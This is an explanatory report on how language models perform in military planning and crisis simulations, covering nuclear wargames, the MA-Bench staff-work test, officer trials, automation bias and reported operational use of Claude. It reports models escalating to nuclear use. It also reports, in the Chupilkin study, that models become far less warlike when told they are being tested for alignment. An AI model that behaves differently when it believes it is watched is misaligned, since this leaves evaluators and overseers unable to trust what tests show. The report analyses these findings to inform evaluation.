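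The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The list of possible actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Its median peak of escalation was 175, the level of nuclear posturing, in the open-ended games and 900, which is above a threat of strategic nuclear attack, in the games with deadlines. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The sample of twelve games is also small.

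The game included random accidents, which always replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. They occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe nuclear action it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, focuses on these accidents. Results that include them reflect the game's rules as well as the model's choices, although accidents do happen in real crises.

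By contrast, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked short questions many times. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear escalation, arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation, then varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

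In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. The average rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

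The consistency results are more relevant to a staff. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This is a strict standard, since a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would meet it on only about 44% of prompts. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and an officer who asked once would not see this variation. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and recommended nuclear use most often.

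Agreement was much higher on other subjects, reaching 99% on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A consistency figure therefore applies only to the type of question it was measured on. Behaviour also varied by subject. Claude was among the less forceful models in escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most.

Other foreign-policy tests go beyond nuclear weapons. A 2025 benchmark from Scale AI, which Drinkall describes, used 400 expert-written scenarios to measure preferences on escalation, cooperation, alliances and humanitarian intervention. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of business students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.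 Each decision offered three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. These agreement rates do not show whether the models or the students chose better, and the students were not officers or diplomats.

### Tests of staff work

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mission analysis, the step at which the invented brigade treated "probably passable to tanks" as a fact. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Each model received all the documents for a crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, and did this at least three times per crisis. The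 20 models included several that were current in October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

Because a mission analysis has no single correct text, the experts listed 1,257 specific things that a good brief should contain or avoid. Another model, GPT-5.6, checked each brief against the list. A brief gains 2, 5 or 9 points for each desirable item, depending on the item's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each harmful mistake. The score is the net total divided by the points available. For example, if a brief gains 300 of the 500 points available for a crisis but loses 18 for two critical mistakes, its score is 282/500, or 0.56.

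The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514. Because the test used only ten crises, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the ranking is not a reliable basis for a buyer to choose between adjacent models. Increasing the models' reasoning effort changed scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them.

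The pattern of failures is more informative than the ranking. Models included 58% of the desirable items that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. They were good at carrying forward constraints from the order but bad at working out what the commander would need to know next. In about 60% of failures on desirable items, the model simply left the item out. In one brief on a crisis in Cuba, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" where the packet named seven governments. The phrase doesn't look wrong, so an officer reading only the brief would be unlikely to notice that the names were missing.

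Models also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief, most often when setting out the known facts. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as confirmed. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth on coverage, so a single accuracy figure would hide the choice between a cautious brief and a fuller one. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message.

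Four human planners helped check the grading by marking a sample of 190 items. They often disagreed among themselves, but on items where they reached a majority, the grading model agreed with it 78% of the time. The count of mistakes is less reliable than the count of omissions. On 22 of the items describing a critical mistake, the planners' majority found the mistake in 9% of cases and the grading model in 45%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues traced part of the problem to confusing wording and corrected 13 items before the main test, but the figure of four mistakes per brief may still be too high.

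The biggest gap is that there is no human score for comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so the researchers did not commission any. A rushed staff might include 80% of the items or only 50%, so 62% could be worse or better than human work. Most of the authors work for Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge and so has an interest in showing that a model needs more software around it. But they published the packets, the briefs and every grading decision, so others can check their work. This also lets developers train on the material, so high scores next year will be weaker evidence.

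#### Systems graded by their makers

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, report far better results for their own planning software: an average quality score of 8.42 out of 10, a 62.3% win rate against plans written by people, and 73% accuracy in forecasting events a year ahead, compared with 68% for experts. These figures deserve little weight without independent testing. The paper says that a panel of 47 senior strategists set the requirements, annotated the training plans and judged the results. If the same people did all three, the system was trained to meet the preferences of those who judged it. The training figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes a collection of 2 billion tokens, or fragments of text, but reports processing 2.048 trillion in the first phase of training, which would mean going through the collection about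 a thousand times.

Zhang and Li, who work for a Chinese state-owned electronics company, make a more modest claim about a method that splits the analysis of simulated battles into smaller tasks and hands calculations and charts to other software. Three people and three language models scored the resulting reports. When the task was to compare several experiments, the human graders gave the largest model's report 8.2 out of 10 with the method and 6.6 without it. This is reasonable evidence that dividing up the work helps. But it is weak evidence about planning a new battle, because layout counted for a fifth of the score and the reports analysed battles that had already been simulated.

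Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design for South Korea that would automate the whole planning phase. They note that public evaluations of such complete systems are still limited because of military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

### Why the results differ

Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of Payne's games, while no model tested by Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. These results can both be right, since much of the gap comes from measuring a share of games in one study and a share of answers in the other. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap has to come from differences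 between the models and from the design of Payne's game, in which each side reacted to the other.

| Study | Role of the model | Possible answers | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power | One of 30 actions per turn | Other models |
| Drinkall | Government in an air war | Three of 30 actions per turn | Law of war, other models |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a state | One of two to five options | Other models |
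| Solopova and colleagues | Government or organisation in a crisis | One of three to six options per decision | Student groups |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Planning staff | A brief of up to 3,000 words | Experts' list of requirements |

A prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models that they were the leader of a country and asked how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The prompt rated the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as low or high, and each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

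Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when the sentence was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. A tester who announces a safety test may therefore measure behaviour that will not occur when a headquarters uses the model. But the sentence also hints at the answer the tester wants, so the experiment does not establish what models do when they only suspect a test.

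A model that must choose from a list cannot ask for more information or propose a deal, so the options on the list affect the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control therefore came from the limited options. Payne's result is harder to explain this way, because the list included concessions and the models did not choose them.

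The role may matter as well. A head of state can start a war, while a staff officer is normally asked how to carry out a mission set by someone else. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and described one of them to the models as unpredictable. Gemini was therefore at least partly following its assigned personality when it called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". An experiment that changed only the role, from president to adviser, would show how much the role contributes, but none of the 2026 crisis studies reports one.

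Finally, these researchers have no agreed correct answers for scoring the models. A model that threatens more often than another may be reckless, or it may be advising a country whose real strategy relies on early threats. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues decline to call the North Korean result a bias. Comparing models with people helps only if the people are a sensible standard, and experts' lists of requirements reflect what one group of planners thinks a good brief contains.

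### What carries over to planning aids

An officer on the brigade staff could fairly object that the nuclear games have little to do with planning a river crossing, since the tool has no missiles to launch, division assigns the mission, and the commander decides. Payne himself concedes in an essay for King's College London that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". The objection is right about the headline numbers, because a rate of nuclear use in a two-player game does not predict how often a planning tool will recommend the wrong crossing.

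It is less convincing for the wargame, where staffs do ask a model to play an enemy. If that model never yields, as in Payne's games, the simulated enemy will defend the far bank to the last soldier, and the staff may ask for more artillery than it needs. Solopova and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their models' explanations, which stressed cooperation and stability and contained little adversarial reasoning. An enemy simulated that way would make the ford look safer than it is. A headquarters can check for both errors by replaying old exercises in which it knows what the opposing commander did.

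The objection is also weaker at higher levels of command. Thunderforge's first customers plan campaigns for whole regions, and one of their staffs' main tasks is to judge whether an opponent will escalate. If a model's estimate changes when someone adds a sentence to the prompt, those staffs need to know, even though an admiral makes the decision.

Experiments on models alone are well suited to showing whether one model drops more warnings than another, whether answers vary between runs, or whether an update has made something worse. A tester can repeat them within days of a new release. To get results that apply to a particular headquarters, the tester should use the system installed there, with its documents and instructions, because nearly all published results describe general-purpose models without such material.

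These experiments leave out the officers who read the model's answers. A brief that covers 62% of the required material could save a staff two days if the officers treat it as a draft and look for the rest, but it could do harm if they take its tidy headings as a sign that the analysis is finished. Repeating the test on the model won't show which will happen, because that depends on what officers do with the text.

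## Trials with officers using the tools

Since 2024 the US Air Force, three military colleges and an Army brigade have tested planning tools with officers, and most report that the work went faster. Few measured how often the officers caught the tools' mistakes. Evidence on that comes mainly from experiments with civilians and from accidents with older air-defence systems.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

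In 2025 the Air Force held three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in Las Vegas. Programmers built software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The official accounts discuss the risks of language models but do not identify which tools used them, so the results are evidence about planning software in general.

ExecutiveGov reported that crews in the first sprint, in April, began by working through a scenario with only their existing tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the Air Force's later claim that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. If the same crews switched to the new software after using their existing tools, some of the gain may have come from practice.

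The July sprint was about matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the ten would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than absurd ones.

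The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Software that proposes some unworkable plans can still match human accuracy, since people also propose plans that fail, but the account gives no error rate for the human teams. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one supplier's output.

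In the third sprint, in September, American, Canadian and British participants had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

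Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately picked problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading beforehand, and people forgot some of it, whereas the software retained it. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all of the material into a form its software could process. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

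The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Weather, which had caused the mistake Claude described, had only a limited role, because the simulation could not fully model it and the organisers had to announce effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% is for software working alone and the 48% is for people without it. In a headquarters, people would use the software, and neither figure shows how many of the bad options they would have approved.

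### Trials at the staff colleges

A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could use a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the supplier's usage data. Use fell after mission analysis, though the students who kept using the tool reported getting better answers. They may have become more skilled, or those who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

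Students used the tool most for subjects outside their own field. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when the exercise cast him as a supply or information planner. Using it this way makes sense for learning, but officers relied on the tool where they were least able to spot a mistake. The college had no comparison group and did not judge the trial by the quality of the plans.

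On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth wargamed a Pacific campaign in two groups, with a language model judging the outcome of each turn. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed one or two, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). The organisers call this a fivefold increase, but the nine turns appear to be the total for both groups. If so, each group completed about 2 to 4.5 times as many turns as a group working by hand.

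After each turn, the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate an answer of 800 to 1,200 words. Most adults need three to five minutes to read that much, so the officers must have read it beforehand, divided it up or skimmed it. They still caught some errors, and raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the enemy's missile salvos. The model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. The organisers report that students using AI identified 40% more risks and possible developments, but don't explain who counted them. The instructors and students who built the tool also wrote the article. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that participants had received two hours of training.

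A different staff group at the college found that the wording of a prompt could bias a wargame's results. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that when the organisers gave the model every friendly action in detail for one course of action, the results consistently favoured friendly forces. For the next course of action, they ran two agents side by side and judged the one with the shorter prompt more realistic. A staff that wargamed its two options with different prompts could therefore choose one because of its prompt rather than its merits.

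In the same game, the model estimated that a battalion sent to pin down a larger enemy force would keep 75% of its combat power. The officers thought this too optimistic. The model's answer cited strong air and artillery support, which the officers had unconsciously discounted. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the estimate fell to 55%. The organisers conclude that the model's logic was sound. The drop shows that the estimate responded sensibly to the inputs, but not that 75% was right. The officers still learned that they had been discounting the support, and exposing such assumptions is one of the main purposes of a wargame.

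*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial with a clearer comparison. Fourteen students analysed a mission mostly by hand in about five hours, while two students set up language-model agents and finished in two hours. The first team used about 70 hours of officers' work and the second used four. The organisers rated the AI team's brief 60% equivalent to the human team's, or 90% excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI team's brief also lacked elements such as risk assessments, and the organisers blamed this on gaps in the agents' instructions.

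The organisers do not name the raters. An equivalence score uses the human brief as the correct answer, so it cannot show which brief was better. It also does not measure the drawback of having twelve fewer officers work through the order. In the river example, the engineer who wrote "probably passable" might have been one of those twelve.

Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes another exercise, in which 61 students played a division staff for two weeks while a language model produced the output of the corps above them. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with the model, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. There was no comparison group. The organisers also fed the summaries back into the system as reference material, so an error in one day's summary could carry over into the next day's. The article warns that officers under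 time pressure may accept such products uncritically.

### A brigade in training

The trial closest to the river example took place at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used several AI tools during a training rotation. Three captains from the brigade's staff describe the results for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage. In one case, the plans officer talked through a defence for 20 minutes in front of a map, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order made from the transcript.

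The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer developed the courses of action themselves, without AI. The officers used the tools beforehand to extract tasks from division's order, and afterwards to put the finished concept into the Army's format. This approach would have kept the brigade in the river example from adopting a machine's three options as its own, but it would not have protected the staff from a bad summary of division's order that had already left out the request to save the bridge.

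The captains describe the tools' errors more frankly than most other accounts do. The errors included wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures (the phase lines, boundaries and points that coordinate units on a map), and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these because they treated all of the tools' output as unchecked. But the list leaves out any errors that nobody caught, and the brigade had no comparison group. The tools also ran on unclassified, connected systems, which a unit in combat might not have.

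### Wargames at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team had access to Donovan, Scale AI's platform, running GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged its use at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for solutions and received a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

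This is an example of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. A bad first idea from a colonel might have anchored the team just as firmly. The evidence comes from one team on one day, using a model that is now old, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal.

They argue more broadly that generative AI cannot make the inferences that an unprecedented situation demands, citing a crisis exercise earlier that month in which Donovan failed to suggest that students consider Taiwan. One omission is very weak evidence for a claim about what all such models can do. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan, so the students had missed it too.

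### The claim of 36% faster planning

Scale AI promises in an advertisement that Thunderforge will cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. Readers can register for an e-book on the public page, but the page gives no method, baseline or number of staff. It also does not define when planning starts and ends, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the time officers spend checking the output.

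The time saved by a 36% cut depends on the baseline. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), the full planning process for a theatre-level operation can take up to two years. A 36% cut would save more than eight months of a two-year process, but less than three hours of an eight-hour exercise. The figure is modest beside the Air Force's claims and may well be accurate for some task, but it remains a supplier's sales figure until Scale AI or one of the commands publishes how they measured it.

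| Trial | People | Comparison | Reported result | Who judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | US, Canadian and British operators | Humans alone against software alone | 48% of human options workable, 97% for the best tool | Air Force, method not published |
| Marine college | A small number of students | None | Most use in mission analysis | Users, by survey |
| Army college wargame | 32 students | Groups working by hand | Nine turns against one or two | Organisers and senior observers |
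| Army college mission analysis | 16 students | 14 by hand, two with AI | Five hours against two | Raters not named |
| Fort Polk | One brigade staff | None | Three orders in about 23 hours each | The staff itself |
| Army War College | One team with AI in a game | Not reported | Flawed plan kept for 30 minutes | Researchers watching |
| Thunderforge claim | Not stated | Not stated | 36% less planning time | Not stated |

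None of the exercise accounts mentions planting known mistakes in a tool's output and counting how many the officers found. Such a test would be simple to add. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the Army took COA-GPT, its laboratory's system for writing courses of action, to a large experiment at Fort Irwin in July 2026. The organizers of an event that size could compare staffs with and without the tool and plant errors for both.

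### How well people catch a machine's errors

Researchers have also studied the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine. The War Zone gives an example from an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter aircraft, where a pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario, then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly they described the adviser as having been tested or trained. A control group received no recommendation.

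People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. People's reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. If the same pattern holds for officers, a two-hour introduction could remove their suspicion without teaching them where the tool fails.

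Officers may be better prepared than the public to use AI. Researchers gave a similar target-identification task to West Point cadets and to civilians of comparable age and education, and found some evidence that the cadets judged AI's benefits and risks more accurately. But both experiments asked for a quick decision about a target, and there are many more places to miss an error in a plan several pages long.

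Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject it is being used for. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught errors in their own fields, whereas the Marine students preferred to use the tool outside theirs. An infantry officer who understands language models well may still miss that a bridge is rated for trucks but not tanks.

Fluent prose makes a model's answers harder to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates improved. The participants were not officers and the models are now old, but the finding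 bears directly on summaries that grow from three pages to 20.

Time pressure adds to the problem. Checking is the easiest step to shorten because a brigade can issue an order that nobody has checked. Probasco and colleagues warn that users' biases may matter most in stressful situations. In the third Air Force sprint, pressure and unfamiliar material caused people to forget some of what they had read before the experiment, and an officer who has forgotten the source material has little to check an answer against.

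### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot batteries use a highly automated system to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of only 11 Patriot launches, and that the second came after the Army had introduced new measures to keep people in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He attributes the two incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures (CNAS, 2017).

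The crews also faced far more aircraft than missiles. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Even if the system had mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a threat, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong most of the time, even though the system would have classified 99.9% of sorties correctly.

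CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It finds that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that these choices can build in automation bias. Patriot crews had learned to rely heavily on the automatic mode, whereas the Navy put more effort into training crews to choose among modes and supervise them. A planning staff faces a similar choice when it decides whether officers should normally edit the tool's draft or write their own and compare the two.

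Training cannot explain the whole difference, because a ship's crew also differs from a land battery in seniority, mission and surroundings. The Aegis record also includes a disaster in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot incidents to flaws in how the military bought and developed the software. Before an earlier Patriot failure, specialists knew that tracking became less precise when the computer ran for a long time, and had written a fix. They gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Better checking by the crew would not have solved that problem. Suppliers of language models are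 at a similar disadvantage when they cannot see how officers use their products.

### When planning outpaces review

Suppose the brigade's staff used to develop three options and spend an hour reviewing them, or 20 minutes each. If a tool now produces 30 options and the staff still has an hour, each option gets two minutes. Whether the final choice gets worse depends on how good the options are and how many faults a two-minute check misses.

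This illustration uses invented catch rates. It assumes that officers catch 90% of faulty options in 20 minutes but only 30% in two minutes, and that they never reject a sound option. The 70% in the table is the share that one Air Force tool got right in July 2025, before an adjustment, and the 97% is the best tool's score in September.

| Options reviewed | Sound before review | Faults caught | Faulty among those that pass |
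|---|---|---|---|
| 3, for 20 minutes each | 70% | 90% | 4% |
| 30, for 2 minutes each | 70% | 30% | 23% |
| 30, for 2 minutes each | 97% | 30% | 2% |
| 3 picked from the 30, for 20 minutes each | 97% | 90% | 0.3% |

With a mediocre tool, the longer list makes an option that has passed review almost six times as likely to be faulty, but an excellent tool leaves the staff better off than before even if they check its options hastily. On these assumptions, the tool is worth the loss of attention once about 94% of its options are sound. A brigade does not know, however, whether 70% or 97% of its tool's options for river crossings are sound, and it cannot work this out from a score on an Air Force problem in Las Vegas.

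The last row is the most useful for a commander. A staff that saves time on drafting can use it to review a few options properly. It should choose options that differ from each other, because 30 plans that cross at the same ford all fail if the ford is mined. The Fort Polk captains similarly write that the real benefit of faster orders was time for the commander and staff to think.

Scale AI sees human review as the bottleneck and argues that commanders should move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise. That shift may be unavoidable in missile defence, where a crew has only seconds to act. A planning staff usually has hours or months, so the case for giving up detailed review is much weaker there, at least until someone has measured how often the tools are wrong.

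### Proposed remedies

#### Human estimate first

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult the tool, so that its first answer does not anchor them. This remedy has the most direct experimental support of any. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made people think before accepting the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing the advice and an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so officers may well try to get around such a step.

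The Marine college's proposal seems to conflict with thinking first, because Chapa and Cantu want teams to use AI at set points throughout planning. Officers can do both if they write down their own analysis before each of those points. At Fort Polk the staff developed its concepts by hand and still finished in about 23 hours, which suggests that thinking first need not add much time.

#### A dissenting second model

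Staffs can also use a second model to criticize the plan instead of improving it. The executive officer at Fort Polk did something similar by having a tool generate hard questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Thunderforge's critic agents have the same purpose. At the Army college, running two agents side by side showed the effect of the prompt.

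None of these trials measured whether a critic helps officers catch more errors. Two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, and even different models will both treat a false statement as true if they read it in the same document. In the river example, a critic that received only the draft estimate would have had no information that cast doubt on the ford. It would have needed the engineer's report, and preferably would have been a different model that ran its own search of the library.

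#### Sources on the screen

Links to sources let an officer check a sentence without redoing the work. Si and colleagues tested this kind of checking in a civilian setting in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024). People who read a model's explanation of whether a claim was true worked faster than people who read retrieved passages, and were about as accurate overall. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong, and showing both together was not clearly better than showing the passages alone.

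This suggests that a link is not enough when a persuasive summary sits beside it. A better design might show the original sentence first wherever the summary changes the degree of certainty. Ordinary software could also check some details, such as whether every unit and phase line in a draft order appears in division's order. That would have caught the invented names at Fort Polk and left the section chiefs more time to assess terrain and the enemy.

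#### Training and certification

Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators learn a system's limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly. The comparison of Patriot and Aegis supports this, but it covers only two cases. For a planning tool, the examination could include finding errors planted in a draft. A unit would then know what share of the errors it catches and could use that figure in place of the invented 90% and 30% above.

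### Loss of skill and the WARP bill

Several of these remedies assume that officers can still plan well enough to notice a bad plan. Wilcox and Metcalf want staffs to stop using the tool whenever they begin to lose their understanding of the operation, and the Fort Polk captains want units to rehearse without it. One reason is that an enemy may jam the network. Another is that officers who always edit drafts may lose the ability to write them.

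The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Spotting growths is also a narrower skill than planning, and planners might lose their skill more slowly, or the loss might be harder to see.

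Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed requiring the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, would require the assessment to start by 1 August 2027 and explicitly includes decision-support tools. Researchers would have to measure performance before people use AI, while they use it and after they lose access to it, and then measure how long the skill takes to recover. The defense secretary would report to Congress one year and three years after the bill became law.

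That design is far stronger than anything in the staff-college trials, but the "before" measurement is becoming harder to obtain. GenAI.mil is already widely used, and the organisers of the November wargame at Fort Leavenworth want AI to become the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year. If the college agrees, it should first have some students plan without AI and keep the results, because later classes may include no one who learned to plan that way.

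## What is known from use in operations

News organisations have reported that US forces used Claude in 2026 in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war against Iran. Unlike staff-college trials, these operations involved a real enemy. But the officers' prompts and the model's answers are secret, and most of the people who have described the model's role spoke anonymously.

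### Venezuela

The evidence on Venezuela is thin. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) mentions reports that Pentagon leaders planned the capture with Anthropic's tools, including Claude. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarises a Washington Post article in which unnamed sources said the military had used the Maven platform, which has Claude built in, "to counter terrorist plots" during the capture.

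The two accounts describe different jobs, planning a raid and countering a plot, and neither reports what officers asked the model, what it answered, or any decision that followed from an answer. Officers plausibly used Claude, because US forces already had it, but its task is unknown. They might have asked it to compare routes into the capital, or just to shorten a briefing. The raid's success doesn't show whether the model helped, because nobody has shown which part of the plan, if any, came from software.

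### The first day of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump's order against Anthropic. Claude was still in the Pentagon's systems at the time. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed on the record on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added. He did not name any product or mention language models in these remarks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify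 top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

The claims about Claude rest on weaker sources. The Washington Post describes the US version of Maven as powered partly by Claude and reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that combining Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts describe the functions of Maven as a whole and do not establish which of them Claude performed.

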